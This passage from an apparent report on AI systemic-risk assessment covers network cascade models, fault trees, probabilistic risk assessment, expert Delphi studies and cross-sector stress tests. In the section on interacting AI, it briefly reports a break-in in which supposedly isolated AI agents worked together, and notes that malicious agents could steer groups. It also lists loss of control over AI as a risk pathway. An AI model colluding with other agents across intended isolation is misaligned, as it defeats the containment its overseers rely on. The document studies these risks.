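The researchers calculated that when the nodes in each network are linked at random, both networks collapse if the share of surviving nodes falls below about 2.46 divided by the average number of links per node. For a single network, the threshold is 1 divided by that average. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes, but the linked pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair collapses abruptly, going from about 31% of nodes working to almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network shrinks gradually instead.

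The result also implies that a few highly connected hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, can make a linked pair of networks more vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easily cut off.

Failures can pass back and forth between networks. In the Italian blackout of 2003, which affected 55 million people, power failures shut down communication switches, and substations then failed because they had lost their control signals, according to *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013). This doesn't show that linking networks always makes them more fragile. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared an abstract model of linked networks with simulations of the Polish power grid. In a real grid, failures don't simply pass to neighbours,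 because electricity from a failed line moves to other lines and can overload a line hundreds of miles away.

In the abstract model, more links between the grid and its communication network always made a collapse more likely. But in two of the three grid simulations, more links made the grid safer, because operators could use the communication network to see overloads and reduce demand in time. More links made the grid less safe only in the third simulation, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers attached to it, a design far from normal industry practice.

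The same question arises when an electricity operator adopts AI. If engineers can carry on without the model, its help with repairs may well prevent more outages than its failures cause. If the model controls switches directly and nobody can take over, the operator is closer to the third design. An assessor who counts only the ways a link can fail, and leaves out the outages it prevents, will find every link harmful.

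Threshold models suit systems with many components that either work or stop, such as hundreds of substations and data centres, if the modeller knows how the components connect. They are a poor choice for three organisations whose services gradually get slower or worse.

### Agent-based simulation

An agent-based simulation represents each organisation or person as a separate software "agent" that follows rules. The agents needn't use AI. For the invented country, the rules might make the hospital move staff to letter-writing after two hours, the bank's customers withdraw cash after a day of blocked payments, and all three organisations ask the rival developer for help. The assessor runs the simulation many times with small random differences and looks at the spread of results.

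This can show outcomes that depend on who acts first. If the bank claims the rival developer's only spare place first, the hospital may still lack a model when its four days run out. In another run, the hospital gets the place and the bank has to wait. The inoperability model gives hospitals the same 12.6% loss every time.

Sellevåg notes that agent-based methods can be quite accurate but need a lot of computing power and data that are hard to obtain. Someone also has to choose the rules the agents follow, and there may be no record of how a hospital behaves when its AI fails. A simulation is worth the effort when people's choices could change the result and the decision it informs is expensive, such as whether to pay for reserve capacity. It usually makes sense to do the simple calculation first to find out which organisations to simulate.

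### Risks from interacting AI systems

When organisations give tasks to AI agents that interact with each other, harm can also spread through the agents' behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, looks for harms that arise from these interactions and cannot be found by examining a single agent. It uses "systemic risk" in roughly its general sense and includes serious damage to social values.

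Some of their evidence comes from experiments by other researchers. In one, agents built on the same language model played a game in which they had to agree on names. Once a minority with a different convention reached a critical size, the whole group adopted that convention, much like the sudden changes in threshold models. A few malicious agents might use the same effect to steer a larger group. In another experiment, groups of agents shared a resource that they needed to survive. Even the best of the 15 language models tested sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of cases. The best models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

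In a third experiment, researchers couldn't predict a group's behaviour by combining the results of tests on its members. This is a serious problem for approving agents one by one. The Hugging Face break-in, in which supposedly isolated agents worked together, shows how much a group can matter in practice. But cutting off communication can also cause trouble. Two agents that had to collect items but couldn't communicate chased each other or blocked a narrow passage instead of dividing the work.

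Darius and colleagues also develop a scenario in which AI agents manage household batteries and appliances, trade power and help to run the national electricity grid. One of the dangers is herding, where many agents react to the same signal in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 homes each have an agent that starts charging a battery at 2 kilowatts when the price falls below a certain level. If they all do so in the same minute, demand jumps by 200 megawatts. Every agent has done what its owner wanted, so no sector has an initial loss to enter in c∗, and the formula would give zero.

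These scenarios show how things could go wrong, but not how likely or how large the harm would be. Grid operators already handle sudden changes in demand. A sensible next step would be to run copies of the actual agents together in a simulated grid and vary how many use the same model.

### Wrong answers from a working system

Inoperability measures missing output, but much of the harm from AI comes from wrong output that arrives on time. When the model misreads dates, the hospital still sends all its letters and the bank still processes all its payments, so their inoperability is zero even though patients come on the wrong day.

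For wrong letters and repeated bad advice, it is better to count the mistakes that get past staff, as in the earlier example of the hospital's 400 letters a day, and estimate the harm each one causes. An assessor could instead treat errors in 5% of letters as a 5% loss, but that would count each wrong letter as a missing one. A missing letter may prompt the patient to phone, while a convincing letter with the wrong date won't. Repeated bad advice is even harder to express as a percentage loss, because each piece may do little harm and the total may only become visible after months.

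The formula becomes useful again once someone discovers the error, because the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator may all switch off the assistant on the same afternoon, causing an outage. The assessor should therefore calculate the damage before and after the discovery separately. Discovering the error quickly reduces the damage from wrong answers, but it may cause the outage before anyone has prepared a replacement.

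### How the calculations compare with real events

Researchers have had few chances to test such models, because most disasters lack reliable figures for the losses they caused. *Are quantitative models for disaster impact analysis accurate?* (Xu and Gao) tests an input-output model on the 2022 lockdown of Shanghai, which was short and whose losses had few other causes. The model estimated the lost economic output for the second quarter at 153.8 billion yuan, within 3.6% of official statistics. The estimate was made after the event, which is an easier test than a forecast.

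On 21 May 2020, before official second-quarter figures existed, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues published a forecast that British economic output would fall by 21.5% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020 (*In and out of lockdown*, 2021). The official estimate was 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

Much of this success came from how the researchers treated dependencies between industries. Under the strictest input-output rule, losing any input reduces production in proportion, so closing restaurants would stop steelmaking because steel companies have canteens. With severe lockdown shocks, that rule predicted an almost complete collapse of the economy. The researchers instead asked industry analysts whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. In their model, only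 critical inputs could limit production, and firms could draw on their stocks. An assessor could similarly ask whether a bank or hospital could keep operating for two months without its AI.

Individual industries were harder to predict. The original forecast was wrong by 14 percentage points for the average industry, and a version revised with hindsight was still wrong by 12. The errors for vehicle manufacturing and air transport were among the largest. A forecast can also get the total right because its errors cancel out, for example if it overestimates the initial shock and underestimates how strongly industries depend on each other.

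Recovery can be harder to predict than the initial fall in output. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports an agent-based simulation of Austria's economy in the pandemic. In the first year, simulated output fell 4.6%, about 70% of the real fall of 6.6%. In the second year, it grew 13.5%, while real output grew 4.6%. The simulated firms rushed to meet demand as soon as restrictions ended, whereas real firms still had supply problems and nervous customers.

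Power cuts are a closer comparison for an AI outage, but the evidence from them is weaker. In *A Risk-based Input-Output Methodology*, Anderson, Santos and Haimes (2007) applied the inoperability model to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and estimated losses of the same magnitude as those in other reports. But the figures in those reports were also estimates, and the researchers used data from the blackout itself to set the model's initial losses.

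Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, ran three models on the Texas blackouts of February 2021. They estimated the initial shock in three ways: from the number of households without power, the electricity not supplied, and satellite images of lights at night. The table gives the resulting indirect losses within the United States.

| Model | What it includes | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
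|---|---|---|---|
| Inoperability | Effects on suppliers | $45 million | $130 million |
| Leontief and Ghosh | Effects on suppliers and customers | $118 million | $340 million |
| Critical input | An equal percentage loss in every industry, because none can work without electricity | $5.8 billion | $16.8 billion |

Changing the data altered each model's estimate by a factor of nearly three, while changing the model and keeping the same data altered the estimate by a factor of about 130. Sprintson and Oughton compared the results with outside estimates, but these ran from $664 million to $27.2 billion, too wide a range to show which model was right.

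None of these tests involved a general-purpose AI model, but whether AI is a critical input would probably matter as much as it did for electricity. An assessor should therefore calculate the losses at least twice, assuming first that staff can work without the model and then that they can't, and publish both figures. Sprintson and Oughton found that the links between industries varied less between methods than the totals did. So the health inspectorate could put more trust in the finding that part of the hospital's loss comes through the bank than in the 12.6% figure.

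## Building chains of events and estimating their probability

The 12.6% loss at the hospital assumes that the developer's service has lost half its capacity. To decide how much to spend on preventing such a failure, an assessor also needs to know how likely it is. Too few AI failures have been recorded to estimate this from past frequency, so assessors usually break the event into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine the results.

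### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe three tools that other high-risk industries use for this.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the harm is a letter that gives a patient the wrong date. In this invented example, the assistant gets the date wrong in 2% of letters, a clerk does in 1%, and nobody notices 10% of the errors. Either mistake can lead to the harm, so the assessor adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap (0.02 + 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.98%). The error must also go unnoticed, so the assessor multiplies by 10%, which gives about 0.3% of letters.

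An event tree starts with one event and works forwards. If the developer releases a faulty update, the vendor's tests either catch it or miss it. If they miss it, the hospital's staff either notice the wrong dates or don't. Each branch ends in a different outcome, from a corrected error to a harmed patient.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect events that affect each other's probability. It is useful when several organisations share a supplier, because news from one of them changes the estimate for the others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the latest update is faulty. A faulty update would produce wrong dates in the hospital's weekly sample 90% of the time, and a sound one would do so 2% of the time because of clerks' mistakes. If the hospital finds wrong dates, the chance that the update is faulty rises to

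0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70%.

The bank should then check its own dates at once, even if it has noticed nothing.

### A chain with three steps

Suppose an assessor wants to know how likely it is that a faulty update will seriously harm patients next year, and has only rough estimates for each step:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases an update that misreads dates | 10% | 30% |
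| The vendor's tests miss the error | 20% | 50% |
| Hospital staff miss it for long enough to cause serious harm | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3% |

The high estimates for the three steps are 3, 2.5 and 4 times the low ones, so the high estimate for the whole chain is 30 times the low one, even though the uncertainty at each step is modest. A fourth step with similar uncertainty would raise that ratio to about 100.

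The two ends of the range are unlikely, because each requires all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Assessors often account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If every value within a range is equally likely and the errors are unrelated, about nine in ten results fall between 0.3% and 1.8%, a sixfold spread. But if one optimistic person supplied all three estimates, the errors are probably in the same direction, and reporting the full range is more honest.

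### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is always correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The third figure should therefore be the chance that staff miss an error that the vendor's tests have already missed. Assessors often estimate each step separately, which works only if the steps are independent.

The midpoints of the three ranges are 20%, 35% and 12.5%. If the steps are independent, the chain has a probability of about 0.9%. But the errors that get past the vendor's tests may be the ones that look most plausible, which are also hard for staff to spot. In the extreme case, the tests miss every error that staff would miss. The chance that both miss an error is then 12.5%, and the chain has a probability of 20% × 12.5% = 2.5%. With the original ranges, the result would be 0.5% to 6%, compared with 0.1% to 3% if the steps are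 independent.

Dependence can also lower the probability. If the staff check the kinds of date that the vendor doesn't test, they might catch everything the tests miss, and the probability would be close to zero. The same three middle estimates are therefore compatible with any result from zero to 2.5%. Asking the vendor and the hospital which errors their checks would catch could narrow this range more than refining any of the three percentages.

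Joint failures are more likely when chains share their first steps, as they were when the ten sectors shared one model. Suppose the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator each have a 0.9% chance of serious harm from a faulty update. They share the first two steps and only their staff checks are separate, so the chance that all three suffer serious harm in the same year is 20% × 35% × 12.5% × 12.5% × 12.5%, or about one in 7,300. Multiplying the three 0.9% chances together would treat every step as separate and give one in 1.5 million, which understates the risk by a factor of about 200.

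### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses trees like these to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events most likely to damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method for general-purpose AI because, unlike a power grid, a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with a new release.

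The assessor first searches for hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, such as planning ability or internet access, the assessor imagines the highest level plausible for this system, keeps everything else the same, and considers what new harm becomes possible. The assessor then looks at pairs of entries, because some are more dangerous together, such as knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network.

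Assessors must also consider harm from a model's incompetence as well as its competence, since it might help an attacker by planning well or send patients to hospital on the wrong day by misreading dates. They are then more likely to find ordinary errors than if they start only from dangerous capabilities.

Next, the assessor traces a path from the hazard to a harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. A list of "propagation operators" describes ways harm might spread or grow. In one example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. The harm accumulates as doctors use the system on more patients, spreads as other health care providers adopt similar models, and becomes established as medical practice adapts to them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for such steps usually rely on expert judgement. For some steps, an assessor could instead calculate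 how losses spread between sectors.

The assessor then gives each scenario one of six severity levels. The levels also cover other harms such as economic and environmental damage, but the number of deaths gives an idea of the scale:

| Severity level | Description | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more |
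| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more |

There are nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. Level 8 means a chance of at least 10% over the assessment period, level 7 means 1–10%, and level 6 means 0.1–1%. A grid converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Such wide bands suit the three-step chain. Its range of 0.1–3% covers likelihood levels 6 and 7, as does the 0.5–6% range for dependent steps. If the harm were 20 deaths, the risk level would be 4 or 5 with either range. The assessor would normally report 5, because the method favours the highest well-supported estimate.

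To show how uncertain the result is, the assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each scenario and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members estimate separately, then compare their reasons wherever the estimates differ widely. The final report card gives the highest risk level for each group of hazards and can also sort the scenarios by their effects on society, such as failures of critical infrastructure.

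Reporting the highest level prevents an average from hiding a serious scenario, but one scenario at level 5 gives the same overall result as fifty. A separate table that counts the scenarios partly corrects this.

The method assesses only one AI system at a time, which is a bigger limitation for work across sectors. Wisakanto and colleagues say the most crucial need is for methods to identify failures correlated across several systems. An assessor could use their method on the vendor's assistant but would need another method to find out whether a rival's assistant would fail on the same dates.

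### Pathways without probabilities

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also traces paths from hazard to harm but assigns no probabilities or severities. The paper covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one possible route between them.

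The flowcharts help show where someone could intervene. For example, data centres that use a lot of energy may increase the use of fossil fuels and so harm the environment. Developers could train models more efficiently at the start of this path, or governments could expand clean energy further along it. Gradual loss of control is harder to stop early because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want. Most precautions therefore have to come later, when society is adapting to the technology.

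Chin compares this last risk to the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A shift to automated trading over several years had made the crash possible. A large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms then erased almost $1 trillion in market value, and prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour.

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it spreads linearly or through feedback, and whether it reaches people outside the activity that caused it. These questions help find effects across sectors, but a single answer for a whole category of risk can be misleading, so it is safer to classify each scenario separately. For example, Chin classifies cyberattacks as linear and confined to those directly involved, even though their listed consequences include damage to critical infrastructure and supply chains.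 An attack on the electricity operator that also shut down the hospital would fit neither label.

A flowchart is quicker to make than a full PRA, and it may be enough if one precaution would obviously block several paths. But it doesn't help an official choose between two precautions that block different paths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that PRA for AI can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. A practical compromise is to draw many flowcharts and estimate probabilities only for the few that affect a decision.

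### How experts produce the estimates

Most of the probabilities have to come from expert elicitation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to the most senior person.

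The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

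### The MIT study of 2026

The largest recent exercise of this kind for AI is the Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, whose main result appeared earlier with the Australian survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, but experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

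For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable loss of something intangible such as democracy. Of the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, these five had the highest expected severity:

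| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals show how much the average varies with the choice of experts, not how far it might be from the truth. The experts expected cost-effective precautions to reduce all 24 risks, but none to below 5%. They expected dangerous capabilities and weapons each to fall to 12%.

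The financial threshold of $100 billion is much easier to reach than a million deaths. It is about 18 times what the CrowdStrike update cost Fortune 500 companies, according to Parametrix's estimate. Experts who gave similar probabilities may therefore have had very different events in mind.

Adding the percentages together would also be wrong. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, since an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both of the first two.

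The experts then rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk. They rated information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. Health care scored high on loss of privacy, discrimination and excessive reliance on AI, while hotels, restaurants, agriculture and the arts scored lower. According to MIT's summary of the study, many sectors face overlapping risks.

The ranking is less useful for infrastructure. The study grouped utilities with shops and transport, and telecommunications with publishing and film, so it can't show whether a power company is more vulnerable than a supermarket. The experts also rated each sector separately, but a sector with a moderate rating may matter most if the others depend on it.

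For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies), rather than to the sectors they had ranked. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but assigned them at most moderate responsibility. One expert argued that developers directly affect the risks because they decide how a model is designed.

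This is a good argument for correcting a shared fault at its source. But the governance actors include sector regulators, so the health inspectorate still has its duties under this finding. Saeri and colleagues also point out that disagreement over who ought to be responsible is largely about values rather than facts, so the finding can't settle it.

### From test results to risk estimates

A few researchers have tried to convert a model's test scores into estimates of actual harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In each, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and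 cause $500,000 of damage per success would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised these figures to 15 attempts and a 3% success rate, the yearly damage would rise to $22.5 million.

To link these quantities to test scores, the researchers took tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each quantity for attackers who had an AI that could reliably solve a given task but none harder. For each step of an attack, the experts assumed that the previous step had succeeded, which accounts for much of the dependence between steps.

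In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in 2025 increased the estimated damage, and an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks increased it significantly more. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the second result is probably more relevant now.

The human experts covered only one scenario, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the others, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts. In the scenario that both covered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The benchmarks also lacked tasks for some steps, such as deceiving an employee, so the experts had to base their estimates for those steps on hacking skill. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

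Other teams have tried similar methods. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Righetti uses capability test results to estimate the likelihood and damage of bioterrorism, and Perrier models how the stages of an AI-related event depend on each other and, when AI data are scarce, uses data from comparable fields.

Most of this work concerns deliberate attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The misread dates should be easier to model than attacks or diffuse risks, because the hospital can measure how often an AI system gets dates wrong and how many of those errors its staff catch.

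### The dispute over numerical estimates

Critics object that such numbers are falsely precise, since a figure like "0.9%" may be the product of three guesses. People are also poor at telling very small probabilities apart, and few could explain why an event has a chance of one in 100,000 rather than one in a million. The result can also depend on how the assessor divides the chain into steps. Someone who thinks a step is 35% likely might split it into two, judge each to be 50% likely, and end up with 25%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed chain will leave out some routes to the event that an expert judging it as a whole might have allowed for.

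Defenders of numerical estimates reply that unstated estimates are worse. A regulator who allows hospitals to use the assistant has in effect judged the risk to be small enough, even if nobody wrote down a number. Words such as "plausible" and "significant" hide disagreements, because two people can accept the same sentence while one means 1% and the other means 30%. They are also hard to prove wrong, whereas if an assessor predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and it doesn't, everyone can see the mistake.

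Murray, Barrett and colleagues also cite aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The comparison is limited because aircraft makers have decades of data on parts that change slowly.

The defenders have the better argument as long as the range is published with the number, because a rough range is often enough for a decision. Suppose the harm at the end of the three-step chain would cost €10 million. An annual probability between 0.1% and 3% means an expected loss of €10,000 to €300,000 a year. A precaution that removed the risk for €5,000 a year would be worth buying anywhere in that range, and one that cost €500,000 a year would not be, on this measure. The hospital would need a better estimate only if the precaution cost something like €100,000 a year. An official who sees only "0.9%"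 can't tell which of these situations applies.

### How accurate such estimates have been

There is almost no record of how accurate estimates of catastrophic AI risk have been. The five-year period in the MIT study doesn't end until 2030, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 20% was a better estimate than 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts had no track record as forecasters and may have volunteered because they were already worried. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, did.

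Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But those forecasts concerned events that would kill about 800 million people, not one million, so the difference doesn't mean that either group was wrong. Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting websites. This is only weak support for their results, because a 2% risk and a 20% risk are also within a factor of ten of each other.

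Similarly, the researchers in the cybersecurity study could measure how closely the experts agreed, but not whether they were right. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others barely widened theirs. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do only a third as well on one measure as attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure.

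The early steps in a chain are much easier to check than the catastrophe at the end. Within a year or two, the vendor could count how many updates introduced date errors and how many of those its tests missed. The hospital could plant wrong dates in practice letters and see how many its staff caught. If the experts had estimated 10–30% for one of these steps and the true figure was 60%, the assessor would know to correct the chain and trust the same experts less on the steps that nobody can test.

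## Running stress tests and exercises across sectors

A stress test checks whether organisations could keep working under a specified severe scenario. Assessors can run one without knowing how likely the scenario is. For example, they could test whether a hospital would keep working if a faulty update made its AI model unusable. If the test showed that the hospital couldn't replace the model in time, its managers would know what to fix, regardless of whether the chance of losing the model was 0.1% or 3% a year.

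Stress tests still depend partly on probability, because someone has to judge whether a scenario is plausible enough to prepare for. That probability is so uncertain that only cheap precautions are clearly worth taking, so stress tests are most useful for finding weaknesses that are cheap to correct.

### How to run a stress test

1. **Service.** Choose a service that people can't do without for long, such as discharging patients from hospital.
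2. **Tolerable interruption.** Decide how much disruption would be acceptable before anyone knows the results. Otherwise it is tempting to set the limit just beyond what the organisation can manage.
3. **Scenario.** Write down what fails, for how long, and what each participant knows at each stage.
4. **First round.** Each participant works out what it would do, without seeing the others' answers.
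5. **Second round.** The organisers compare the answers, look for plans that conflict, and send everyone a new version of the scenario that includes the other participants' reactions.
6. **Point of failure.** Make the scenario gradually worse until the service exceeds its limit.

Suppose the developer's model becomes unusable in the invented country. According to the hospital's dependency map, its staff could write letters by hand for four days, because they can write 300 of the 400 letters needed each day and a backlog of 400 would be unsafe. In the first round, the hospital says it would hire three temporary clerks, each able to write 30 letters a day. The backlog would then grow by only ten letters a day, and the hospital would easily last the three weeks it needs to switch to a rival's model.

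Suppose a hospital, a bank and an electricity operator all lose the same AI model in an exercise. Each plans to hire three clerks from the same agency, but the agency has only three in total, so in the second round the hospital gets one.

| Temporary clerks at the hospital | Letters written per day | Growth in backlog per day | Time until the backlog is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 390 | 10 | 40 days |
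| 2 | 360 | 40 | 10 days |
| 1 | 330 | 70 | Just under 6 days |
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 4 days |

The hospital's plan fails if it loses a single clerk. As with the rival developer's spare capacity, the problem appears only when the organisations compare their plans. The hospital could fix it cheaply by reserving the clerks in advance.

The sector agencies are still essential. The health inspectorate, for example, is the right body to judge whether 400 late letters are dangerous, and it can order the hospital to take part. If a government can't afford a large joint exercise, each agency could put the same scenario to its own sector and share the answers with the other agencies. That would have been enough to discover the shortage of clerks.

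### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from a collapse and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Banks use these tests to find out what would put them out of business. The method resembles a fault tree, but it is used to find the smallest shock that would cause the collapse, and it doesn't require probabilities.

The organisers might begin with a week in which the bank, the hospital and the electricity operator all have to suspend an essential service. The participants then look for causes. The failure of one data centre isn't enough, because the cloud host's second one takes over within six hours. A faulty update isn't enough either if the developer can return to the previous version the same day, but it could be if the developer deletes old versions to save money. The participants would then have found a hazard that nobody had recognised.

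Someone still has to imagine the collapse, as with a fishbone diagram. Participants may also stop at the first explanation they find, so it makes sense to ask them for several unrelated ones.

### A financial exercise in which reactions mattered

Finance has the most developed stress tests. In a conventional test, supervisors apply the same hypothetical recession to each bank and check whether it would have enough capital to absorb the losses. The Bank of England (2024) notes that such tests typically cover a single sector and leave out its interactions with the rest of the financial system. In June 2023, the Bank launched a "system-wide exploratory scenario" with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds.

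The scenario was a sudden geopolitical crisis that shook markets for ten business days and bankrupted a hedge fund that was not among the participants. Over several rounds, the firms explained how these events would affect them and how they would respond. In doing so, they supplied the reactions that the builder of an agent-based simulation has to guess.

The firms' reactions made the shock worse. Many insurers, funds and other non-banks had expected to borrow extra cash from banks, with government bonds as security, but the banks generally wouldn't lend more at the start of the crisis. Each side's plan was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible. Several kinds of firm also tried to sell corporate bonds at once, and buyers became scarce. The government bond market coped because sales and purchases roughly balanced, but if firms had sold more, banks would soon have become unwilling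 to buy.

The Bank concluded that studying each sector separately would not have revealed these interactions. It also warned that a different shock or different starting positions would have produced different outcomes. The conflicting plans are probably the most useful finding, because firms can correct them whatever the next crisis is.

The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. That is acceptable for bond markets, but an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period, so exercises about AI need to be smaller and more frequent. France began its own system-wide exercise in 2025, and the Banque de France (2026) has compared the lessons of both exercises for the G7.

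### How AI could make finance less stable

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, offer a way to choose scenarios for financial tests. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, and they use "systemic risk" in its general sense, applied to finance. They match eleven features of AI, such as its speed, users' excessive trust in it and its dependence on past data, with five sources of instability:

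| Source of instability | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Depositors can withdraw money at once, but the bank has lent it for years | People discover an error in an AI system and all rush to undo decisions based on it |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same risk | Similar models recommend similar investments |
| Interconnectedness | One institution's losses pass to others | A few AI suppliers link many institutions |
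| Lack of substitutes | A critical service has very few suppliers | Changing to another AI supplier is slow and expensive |
| Leverage | Investors use borrowed money, which magnifies losses | AI systems react to bad news in the same way and deepen the fall in prices |

The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. Concentration among suppliers and the use of similar models each contribute to four. Cecchetti and colleagues caution that these counts don't measure severity. Untested legal status, for instance, contributes only to the lack of substitutes, but a court ruling that took a widely used model off the market could still do great damage.

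Traditional stress tests trace losses through a table of what banks owe each other. Two banks that have never lent to each other look unrelated in this table, even if a flaw in an AI model they share could stop both. To fill this gap, supervisors could use the banks' dependency maps to add a second table showing which models each bank uses for which services.

Cecchetti and colleagues think the existing tools of financial regulation are probably sufficient if authorities recalibrate them. Banks might need more capital and more assets they can sell quickly. Exchanges could make wider use of circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price movement, and central banks might have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. They also suggest labelling financial products that use AI, requiring AI suppliers to bear some of the risk, and having institutions prove that they understand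 the systems they use. Supervisors would need more specialist staff and computing power.

Most of these tools limit financial losses and panics. They help less when a service stops working, because a bank with twice as much capital can still block legitimate payments. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that supplier concentration and the use of similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the present framework. They also note that the failure of an AI system in an electricity grid or telecoms network could paralyse digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis. To test that scenario properly, financial supervisors would have to include the grid or telecoms operator in the exercise.

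### AI scenarios in British tests

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on financial regulators to run stress tests for AI-driven shocks, as Gerace (2026) reported in *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*. Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) replied in April with *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreeing that such tests are valuable. The Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and core markets, working with foreign counterparts to study when AI trading agents might herd, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. An industry taskforce had also published two scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Breeden wrote that, on the evidence so far, financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

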